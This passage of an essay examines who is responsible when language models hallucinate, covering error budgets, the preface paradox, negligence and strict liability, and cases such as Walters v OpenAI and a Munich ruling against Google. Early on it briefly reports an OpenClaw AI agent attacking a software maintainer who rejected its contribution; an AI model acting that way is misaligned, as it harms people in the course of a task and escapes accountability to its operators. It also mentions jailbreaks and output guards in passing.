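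The many-hands barrier is probably higher for language models than it was for software in 1996. One company may train the model, another may build a chatbot on it, and a third may give the chatbot to caretakers who ask about lifts. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers design these models for general use while others apply them to specific tasks, so each side can say that checking was the other's job. They suggest audits at every stage instead of one at the end, and they regard tracing the harm as a difficult but solvable technical problem.

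Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. In *No One to Blame*, they argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, and that some organisations benefit from this. They used published research and 27 interviews to identify 20 conditions that can make accountability impossible, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the person running it.

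This is one case, and the researchers who applied the list had also written it, so it can't show how common the problem is. Their argument also applies only under the current arrangement, which would change if every agent had to have a registered operator. Until a change like that is made, Perrow's remedy of restricting a system seems more appropriate than Nissenbaum's remedy of making somebody pay, because nobody can collect payment from an operator they can't find.

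Software is the closest of the three precedents in one respect, since a bug, like a hallucination, repeats in every copy of a program. But a programmer can usually trace a conventional bug to a faulty line, correct it and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else has changed. When a model gives a false load limit, there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can retrain the model to fix that answer, but this may alter its answers to other questions, and they have no complete specification of what it should say.

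A standard of care for language models therefore can't require developers to find and remove every error beforehand, but it can require them to test the model on the kinds of questions people will ask. It can also require them to tell the companies that use the model where it is unreliable, so that those companies can restrict its use.

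## Whether unavoidable error excuses those who build and use the systems

A standard of care makes sense only if people can be at fault for falling below it. A short argument seems to show that nobody can be at fault for a hallucination:

1. Nobody is to blame for what they could not have avoided.
2. Nobody can avoid hallucination, because every language model hallucinates.
3. So nobody is to blame for hallucination.

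A company that answers a complaint by saying that all models make mistakes is relying on something like this argument, though hardly anyone states it so bluntly, and Bowen Xu doesn't make it at all.

The first step is right if "could not have avoided" covers everything that led up to the event. A driver who has fallen asleep can't avoid the car in front, but could have stopped for a rest an hour earlier, so most people would blame the driver for the crash. A developer or a company likewise has many chances to prevent an error before a user types a question.

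The second step is ambiguous. A system that answers enough questions in an open world will very likely make some errors, but the conclusion requires that nobody could have prevented the particular error that did the harm. Similarly, a goalkeeper will almost certainly let in some goals over a season, but that doesn't show that the goalkeeper couldn't have saved a particular slow shot.

Some error can be certain even when someone could have prevented each individual error. Suppose a warehouse ships ten parcels an hour and its inspector has time to check nine. The inspector could check any one of them, but one always ships unchecked. This partly supports the excuse, because it would be unfair to blame the inspector for a broken vase merely because checking that parcel was possible. But if the inspector skipped a parcel marked "glass" to check nine boxes of socks, blame seems fair. The judgement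 depends on what prevention would have required and how people used the time and effort they had.

The mathematics doesn't settle either point. *Hallucination is Inevitable* doesn't explain the errors that models make on problems they are capable of solving. Suzuki and colleagues trace practical failures to data and algorithms, which people choose.

### The preface paradox

An author can check every claim in a book and still expect some to be wrong. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, starts from the custom of thanking colleagues in a preface and taking responsibility for any remaining errors. Some authors go further and state that there are errors. Makinson's example is a 1952 mathematics book by R. L. Wilder, who thanks his colleagues and adds that its errors "are not their fault".

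The author believes each statement in the book. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. If the book makes 1,000 statements, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

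Makinson tentatively proposes that each belief can be rational on its own even though the whole set is not. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational.

On any solution to the preface paradox, an author who admits in the preface that the book contains errors still needs grounds for each claim. Suppose the author invents a reference because the real one is hard to find. It may be true that every long book contains mistakes, but that doesn't excuse the invention. Shaffer (2018), in *Safety and the Preface Paradox*, traces the puzzle to the fact that large, difficult tasks typically involve errors even when people do their best to be careful, which an author who invents a reference has not done.

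Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, rather like a preface in which an author admits that the book may contain errors. The notice is true and worth having. It is a reasonable defence when a system had good evidence for an answer that turned out to be false. But it does not justify a model giving 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, because the model had no evidence for that date.

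The authors Makinson describes also accept responsibility for the errors they predict, whereas the excuse uses the prediction to refuse it. (Makinson thinks this acceptance is usually "a social ritual", so the custom doesn't prove much about ethics.)

### What inevitability covers

In the lift example, finite experience explains only why the model's best guess at the load limit was wrong. The model also stated the guess as a fact, the property company let it answer questions about lifts, and nobody checked the answer, all of which people could have prevented.

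Someone might reply that checks are also bound to fail. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers guards, which are programs that inspect a model's output and block whatever a policy forbids. It proves that if the model can produce every possible text, a perfect guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. This is because either one could serve as the other. No algorithm can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is true, so no guard can block all the false statements and pass all the true ones.

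The theorem by Amer and colleagues gives no minimum error rate for ordinary use, and it still allows exact checks against a register. They also deny that it excuses anyone, calling it "a moral failure" to shed responsibility by citing either the promise of a perfect guardrail or the impossibility of one.

### How knowing about errors creates duties

Anyone who defends an error as inevitable also admits that errors of that kind were predictable. This makes the defence a reason for more responsibility, because people have more duties towards a danger they know about than towards one that surprises them.

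In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the responsible AI consultant Alexandra Frye argues that companies have a duty to anticipate hallucination, monitor it and respond. Frye borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which is what people know they don't know, and opaque ignorance, which is what they haven't yet imagined. A company can't test for a danger that nobody has imagined. But hallucination falls under conscious ignorance, because everyone in the industry knows that chatbots confidently make things up, even if nobody knows which answer will be false next.

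Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reach a similar view after reviewing 122 studies of accountability for language models. They conclude from the mathematical results that hallucination must be "governed rather than waited out". They overstate the mathematics, since the statistical floor applies only to base models, but the weaker fact that current systems still make errors is enough to support their conclusion. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats inevitability as a reason for regulation, aimed at reducing and managing errors instead of eliminating them.

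*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to lawyers who file invented cases and then plead that the model was a "black box". The paper simulates a much simplified transformer writing a brief, with four kinds of legal text represented as short lists of numbers. At each step the model produces whichever kind best matches a weighted average of the text so far. It restates the facts twice, gives six pieces of correct analysis and then switches to a fabricated case. The paper concludes that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk.

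The simulation is weak evidence for this because its numbers are assumed. With those numbers, fabricated text matches a run of correct text better (0.72) than more correct text does (0.64), so a long enough run of correct analysis was bound to end in fabrication. But the legal point doesn't depend on the simulation. Lawyers can foresee that a system may invent cases because other lawyers have already filed invented ones.

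Developers and companies that foresee an error have a duty to warn users, and the warning should be specific. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is much less useful to a caretaker than "This chatbot has no records for lifts installed before 1990". Where a warning isn't enough, developers and companies should limit what the system does.

They also have to monitor it, because a caretaker who gets one wrong load limit can't tell whether it was a rare slip or a regular fault. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) develops this point for chatbots used as companions, where harms such as dependency build up slowly. The developer can see the pattern across many users, which an individual user can hardly do. On this view, developers breach a duty if they could detect such a pattern and don't, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. They also evade that duty if they design a system so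 that they won't know, although a design that really protects privacy can limit how much monitoring the duty requires.

That last rule matters because a company that measures its errors can create evidence against itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a case in which oil companies' internal documents about contamination established that the harm was foreseeable. If companies were held responsible only for errors they had measured, their safest policy would be not to measure them.

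Frye, following the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, argues that even when nobody could have foreseen a harm, a company owes a quick remedy, an honest account, fair compensation and changes that make a repeat less likely. The case is stronger for hallucinations, because developers can foresee them and budget for the harm, as the planners of a vaccination programme can.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence may be hard to prove against developers of AI agents, which can act on their own and cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. This is a fair point about an agent that does something nobody had thought of, but a chatbot stating a wrong figure is a familiar problem. The paper also warns against accepting developers' confident predictions of benefits while they insist that harms are impossible to predict.

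### An invented error budget

An error budget here divides a system's errors by who could have prevented them. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish four groups: providers, who supply the model; integrators, who build a product around it; deployers, who put the product into use; and overseers. In the following example, all figures are invented. A chatbot for caretakers gives 10,000 answers in a year, and 600 of them are false.

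| False answers | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | The model guessed, although its word probabilities showed that it was unsure | Provider | Train it to abstain |
| 150 | The right answer was in the company's documents, but the search missed it | Integrator | Repair the search |
| 100 | The chatbot answered questions for which the company had no records | Deployer | Block those questions |
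| 60 | A reviewer with a few seconds per answer approved a false one | Deployer and overseer | Give reviewers more time and the source document |
| 30 | The answer contradicted a sign in front of the caretaker | User | Read the sign |
| 60 | Strong evidence supported an answer that turned out to be false | Nobody, at reasonable cost | None |

The excuse covers only the 60 errors in the last row, which make up a tenth of the errors and 0.6% of the answers. The other 540 were avoidable, even though it was practically certain from the start that the chatbot would get something wrong.

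"Reasonable cost" involves a judgement. Suppose that training the model to withhold its 200 bad guesses would also make it decline 150 questions that it would have answered correctly, and that each correct answer saves a caretaker ten minutes. Caretakers would lose 25 hours. That loss is reasonable if the bad guesses include load limits, but not if they only concern the colour of a carpet.

The table also simplifies by giving each error one main cause. The provider could have prevented all 200 of the model's guesses, but the deployer might also have been able to stop 120 of them by blocking certain topics. The totals for what each party could have prevented would then add up to more than 600, because those 120 guesses would be counted twice, as happens whenever two people could each have stopped the same accident.

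A company can draw up a real table like this only if it records each question, the documents the search found and the answer. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, an organisation can't explain or correct an error it has no way to identify. The last row also needs regular review as checking tools improve.

### The best case for accepting error

There is a good practical reason for the reframing: a company that promises a chatbot free of hallucinations will probably break the promise, and customers who believe it will stop checking. Amer and colleagues also call promises of general perfection an ethical failure, because no one can keep them. They recommend that a policy state which errors are acceptable, how often, and for what kinds of use and attacker. It should also state who reviews the cases that go wrong.

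Accepting that some error is unavoidable can also help a company spend money where it prevents more harm. Suppose the company with the 600 false answers can afford either further training, which would remove 40 of them, or the repair to its search, which would remove 150. A manager who wants a perfect model may choose the training, while one who accepts that the model will keep making mistakes has more reason to repair the search.

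Part of that spending goes on deciding which answers need review. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a program finds that a clinical guideline supports three of the four claims in an answer, a score of 0.75. That is below the deployer's threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. A lower threshold would let more false answers through, and a higher one would send reviewers more good answers. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a matter of accountability and want the deployer to record the reasons for it.

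Demanding zero error can also cause harm. The easiest way to meet that demand is to block nearly every answer, and Amer and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this is harmless, since a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy.

All this supports accepting a stated error rate, with a named person who answers for it. Bowen Xu's advice to tolerate hallucination specifies neither.

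### Whether the word "hallucination" shifts blame

Tshilidzi Marwala shares the Untangled essay's worry about the word "hallucination". In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, Marwala thinks the word lets developers and companies "off the hook" and prefers terms such as "data-driven fabrication" and "model confabulation".

"Confabulation" has much the same problem, because it also comes from psychology. It may sound even more forgiving, since people who confabulate don't mean to deceive anyone. Others prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true. That fits a model that names three different birthdays in a row, and is less forgiving. But taken literally, it still describes a speaker's attitude, and it is doubtful that a model has one. The word fits better as a criticism of people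 who release a system without caring whether its statements are true.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) measured how often computer scientists describe their systems in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". Among abstracts of papers on large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They argue that the word "hallucination" hides the mechanism and may lead researchers towards remedies borrowed from human psychology. They accept that human terms are often useful, for instance in explaining AI to people outside the field.

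These figures show that the habit is common, but they don't show that it changes whom people blame. An experiment could test whether it does by describing the same accident to different groups as a hallucination, a false statement or a product fault, and asking each group who should pay. Until someone finds a large effect, "hallucination" is worth keeping because users already know the word and take it as a warning of a real danger. Writers can avoid most of the problem by changing the subject of the sentence. Readers will find it much harder to forget the company if they read "the company's chatbot gave a false load limit" instead of "the AI hallucinated".

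### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning system causes harm but no person seems fully responsible, because nobody controlled or foresaw what it did. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the idea to hallucination. Researchers can describe a model's general tendencies but can't easily explain why it produced a particular word, which gives each of the many people involved another excuse.

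Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility in such cases rather than too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged it off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener's explanation is that people must answer for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it, though he may deserve no blame.

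In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener concludes that both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, Kiener holds that one person's responsibility does not shrink just because others are responsible too.

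This suits the error budget well, where several parties could have prevented the same false answer. It also means that a provider can't excuse itself by saying others were partly at fault. Even if someone else failed to check the answer, the provider still has a duty to explain why the model guessed.

Answering for an error demands more of a company than of the lorry driver, for whom "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough. To show that it did its best, a company would have to explain what it tested, what it knew about the error rate and why it let the chatbot answer. Any avoidable error would tend to come out in the explanation, and the company could then be blamed for it. Kiener admits that holding everyone to account is impossible when hundreds of people contributed, and that picking out a few is arbitrary. One remedy is for a suitable person or organisation to volunteer to answer.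 A company could do this before anything goes wrong by naming who will deal with complaints.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) concludes that the responsibility gap is either the old problem of many hands or a question about whether a group can be responsible as a group. On either reading, AI has made a familiar problem worse without giving anyone a new excuse. Nguyen and colleagues are less optimistic about accountability. They note that organisations can shield themselves by presenting an AI system as objective and independent of human influence. A company that chose an arrangement in which nobody can be held responsible should at least be held responsible for choosing it.

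Ordinary people seem to divide responsibility among many parties. Noh's *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* combines the results of psychological experiments and finds that people treat some AI systems as moral agents, even without thinking them conscious or free, and also hold users, programmers and manufacturers responsible. Noh finds this close to the view that humans who are causally accountable for what an AI system does may face sanctions whether or not they intended it. People could be wrong about this, but the experiments suggest that a company won't persuade the public by blaming the machine alone.

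Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible for their errors. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake it could answer for, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. In Keshet's view, language models are similar because they select words from a probability distribution and can't commit themselves to a statement, so responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

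Philosophers who define agency by what a system does, and not by what its states mean to it, will disagree that a model can't deserve blame. This dispute matters less for hallucination than it seems, because if blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame on another, the people who build and use a model would be just as responsible even if the model deserved some blame too.

### What users owe

Users share responsibility for a chatbot's errors because they often could have checked its answers. But checking takes time, and a chatbot is of little use if verifying each answer takes longer than finding it by other means.

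Suppose a correct answer is worth v to the user, a false one that the user relies on does harm h, and the chance that it is false is p. A check costs c and always reveals an error. The user can then expect:

- (1 − p)·v − p·h from relying on the answer unchecked
- (1 − p)·v − c from checking it first
- 0 from ignoring it

Checking an answer is better than relying on it blindly when the cost of the check, c, is less than the chance that the answer is false, p, multiplied by the harm a false answer would do, h. Suppose an answer is worth £5 and has a 6% chance of being false, and a check costs £8. Checking is never worthwhile in this case, because it costs more than the answer is worth. If a false answer would cost £20, relying on it gains £3.50 on average, so the user can reasonably rely on it. If a false answer would cost £1,000, relying on it loses about £55 on average, so the user should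 ignore it and either do without an answer or get one from a better source.

Users have a duty not to act on an unchecked answer when the expected harm, including harm to other people, is too great, but they don't have to check everything. A caretaker who saves five minutes by not walking to the lift to check an answer is mostly risking the passengers' safety. Professionals likewise have a stricter duty than other users because their clients and patients suffer the harm.

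Spot checks can give false comfort. If a legal brief has 20 citations and one is invented, checking five at random will find it only a quarter of the time. Restrepo and colleagues point out that lawyers may check the opening paragraphs, find them accurate and relax just before the fabrication appears. A lawyer therefore has to check every citation, which is quick with a good database.

Users also need to know how likely an answer is to be wrong, and they rarely do. An average error rate helps, but a rate for the kind of question they are asking would help much more. Developers and deployers are in the best position to measure these rates, so a company that keeps them to itself has a weak case for blaming users who trusted its system too much. Amer and colleagues similarly argue that people who oversee a system need enough information, time and authority to question its output, and that adding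 a human approval step doesn't provide these.

A developer might still argue that a user who failed to check broke the causal chain between the model and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would limit this kind of defence to sophisticated jailbreaks, in which someone deliberately tricks a model past its safeguards. A caretaker who believes a plausible answer is doing what the product invites people to do. A company that sells a chatbot on the promise that it saves caretakers an hour a day can't fairly blame them for not checking its answers if proper checking would take more than an hour.

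## How courts and regulators treat known unreliability

Companies and lawyers have told judges that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, or that the person who relied on it should have checked. OpenAI won a case partly with this argument, but Air Canada and Google lost, and it now hurts lawyers who cite invented cases more than it helps them. The result depends largely on what the judges had to decide: whether a reader believed the falsehood, whether the company took reasonable care, or only whose statement it was.

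An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. According to another page of the site, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

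Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. (The conversation took place in the month that ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was probably a much simpler program.)

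### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a group both were associated with. The summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended before the lawsuit began, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

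*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three grounds for the decision, each sufficient by itself. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him that it could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it sometimes invented things. So the warnings helped OpenAI, but only because Riehl, the only person who read the statement, had taken them seriously.

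The second ground was fault. Walters's lawyer argued, according to the ABA Journal, that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Such a rule, she wrote, would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he didn't contest the testimony of OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading.

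The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

OpenAI's victory is a weak guide to how other cases will be decided. If Riehl had believed the accusation and published it, the first and third grounds might well have failed. The second might fail against a claimant with better evidence, for instance that OpenAI's training rewarded guessing and that a known, affordable change would have reduced the guessing. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that judges apply to it, so OpenAI can meet that standard more easily than smaller developers can.

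### The Munich ruling against Google

A year later Google lost a case about its AI Overviews, the language-model summaries that appear above ordinary search results. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered the company to stop spreading a series of statements about a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries.

The publisher runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed that name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026 the overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publisher to other companies. The publisher supplied a sworn statement that no such link existed, and Google produced nothing to contradict it. The first source cited in the overview was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

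The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google's main defence was that it had only displayed other people's content. For this reason, German courts require the operator of an ordinary search engine to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges thought an overview was different because the model had written an answer in its own words, with its own headings and advice, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the model, and it could have checked the overview against those pages without contacting anyone. The judges also saw that the search engine rule would leave victims with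 little protection. Victims couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check it by following the links. The judges accepted that this might be true but said it doesn't usually free anyone from liability for a statement. They compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A headline that makes complete sense by itself can mislead such readers, even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

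Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, says that Google relied on a notice reading "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". He compares this to a friend who confidently gives wrong directions and then adds that nobody is perfect. Such a friend still owes an apology. But the published judgment doesn't mention the notice, and the judges found no sign in the overview that it might be unreliable. They rejected the argument that users know about AI's mistakes. It is less clear how they would have treated a prominent warning inside the text.

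The care Google took with its model made no difference either. Under the German rule the judges applied, a court can order whoever causes this kind of harm to stop, whether or not they were at fault. Google also pointed out that the overview had since changed and no longer included the old text. The judges replied that an injunction was still necessary because nobody could rule out Google's algorithms producing the text again. Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000.

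Google did not have to pay damages, because the publisher had asked only for an order to stop. German law generally requires fault before a court awards damages for this kind of harm, so Google's care could still matter in a later claim for money. The difference in remedy also explains part of the contrast with *Walters*, in which the claimant wanted damages and had to prove fault. The audiences differed too. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, whereas anyone who followed Google's own search suggestion could have read the overview.

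The ruling may not last. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, and a spokesperson quoted by Security Management called the decision "not yet final".

On 1 June, four days after the Munich decision, a regional court in Berlin took a different view of AI Overviews (LG Berlin II, 2026). It rejected the claims of a perfume company that had complained that Google's AI texts recommended cheaper imitations of its brands. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the judges thought users would see the texts as a way of presenting search results and not as Google's own advertising. The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), and fears that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement would encourage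 companies to block too much.

That worry is reasonable, but the Berlin case is weak authority on hallucination because it concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the AI texts largely matched the linked search results. The Munich overview contained claims that no linked page supported, and the publisher most needed to stop those claims.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers have had the least success with the argument that AI errors are nobody's fault. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. They said they hadn't known it could invent cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. Restrepo and colleagues explain that he sanctioned them less for using ChatGPT than for vouching for the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

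The American Bar Association and several state bars have since told lawyers that they must understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients, which makes ignorance a much weaker excuse. Similar cases have continued. A federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, and a senior barrister in Australia apologised for citing invented judgments in a murder case. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI material. It held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025 and has grown since. Many entries involve people who represented themselves. The true number of cases is higher, because the database can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

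Courts make whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. In American federal courts, Rule 11 treats a signature as a promise that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing. A program can't make that promise, and no court can discipline it. The signer is also well placed to catch errors that the opposing lawyers and the judge would otherwise have to find.

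Courts can hold lawyers responsible for fake citations even when someone else used the chatbot. In a 2025 English case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist, and the solicitor said he had relied on his client's research. The High Court still referred him to his regulator because checking the law was his job.

Courts do not automatically punish every false citation. In *United States v. Cohen*, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, gave his own lawyer three cases that Google's chatbot Bard had invented. The judge criticised both men but imposed no sanctions because he did not find bad faith.

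Restrepo and colleagues argue in a March 2026 paper that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. This changes little for lawyers, as the paper largely concedes, because existing rules already require them to check the output. Foreseeability could matter more for the companies that sell the tools. The paper mentions *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed product liability and negligence claims over an algorithm's design to proceed. But no settled rule yet makes a vendor liable for a case its tool invented, and *Walters* shows that a claimant may have to prove both that the company knew about errors and what it should have done about them.

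### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He proposed that a person owes a precaution if

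B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. To compare several precautions, P has to be the amount by which each one lowers the probability.

Suppose the property company whose chatbot answers caretakers' questions about lifts faces a 1 in 200 chance each year that a false load limit leads to an accident, and an accident would cost £2 million. The numbers in this example are invented. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. The company could block questions about load limits, which would remove nine-tenths of the risk, because the filter would miss some caretakers' phrasings. It could then pay an engineer to read every answer before a caretaker receives it, which would remove the rest.

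| Precaution | Burden per year (B) | Fall in yearly probability (P) | P × L | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block questions about load limits | £500 | 0.0045 | £9,000 | Yes |
| Pay an engineer to read every answer | £60,000 | 0.0005 | £1,000 | No |

If the company doesn't block the questions and a lift injures someone, the company is negligent. It can't defend itself by proving that every language model makes errors, because the formula depends on the price of this precaution, and £500 is less than £9,000. The fact that errors are inevitable helps the company only where it raises B, the cost of the precaution. If no precaution could have prevented an error at any price, the company had no duty to take one.

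Suppose the company does block the questions, but one gets past the filter and an accident happens. The company took every precaution it owed, so it wasn't negligent and the injured person gets no compensation from it.

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the £2 million. The injured person would still need to prove the harm and its cause, and usually a defect if the claim concerns a product, but not that the company was careless. It would therefore be no defence that the company couldn't reasonably have prevented the error, or even that the error was inevitable.

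Strict liability doesn't require the company to be perfect. With the filter in place, its expected bill is £1,000 a year, so it still wouldn't pay an engineer £60,000 and would more likely buy insurance. But it would have a reason to look for cheaper precautions that no claimant knows about, and to stop the chatbot discussing lifts if the service isn't worth £1,000 a year. Strict liability would also help people like Walters who can't show what a careful developer would have done, which is partly why it appeals to Nissenbaum and others who want software producers to pay for defects.

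Judge Cason objected that a developer would then be liable for every mistaken output. For physical injuries, that may be a fair condition of selling the product. Strict liability for speech is more worrying, because a company that had to pay for every false sentence about a person might refuse to provide true ones. The US Supreme Court has held since 1974 that the Constitution bars defamation liability without some fault, at least where the statement concerns a matter of public interest. An American court therefore couldn't simply copy the Munich approach in a claim for damages.

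### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two. If the technology makes proving this excessively difficult, a judge can presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

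Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. People don't seem entitled to expect a chatbot to be right every time, so a false answer doesn't prove a defect by itself. But the directive's introductory text states that a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to an injured person. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes therefore probably wouldn't protect a company that let it give caretakers load limits without any records.

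The directive also gives a manufacturer a defence against liability if scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the particular company knew. The typical case would be a medicine with a side effect that no existing test could have revealed.

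Hallucination fits this defence very badly, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have prevented it. A company that cites theorems and years of published research to show that all models make errors also proves that the danger was well known. The defence might still cover a new kind of failure that nobody had documented, although EU countries can withhold it for some categories of product.

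The directive's limits will probably matter more to claimants than this defence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data, but not damaged reputations or purely financial losses, so Walters, Moffatt and the Munich publisher couldn't have used it. It also doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

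Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is more like that column or like a fault in a machine. If the property company connected its chatbot directly to a lift's overload cut-out, a false limit would look like defective software. If a caretaker instead read the figure and loaded the lift, the developer could argue that it supplied only information. That argument seems weak where the software, rather than a human author, generated the falsehood, but courts may not agree.

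### False personal data and the noyb complaints

People can also use European data protection law, which doesn't require them to prove an injury. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase any that are wrong. The GDPR protects only living people, so the Munich publisher couldn't rely on it.

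noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, in April 2024, went to the Austrian data protection authority and concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's. According to noyb, OpenAI said it had no way to correct the date. It could only block it, and that would have blocked other information about the person too.

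The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. A Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argues that a small notice about possible mistakes doesn't release OpenAI from its legal duty to be accurate. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it access to web search, but noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

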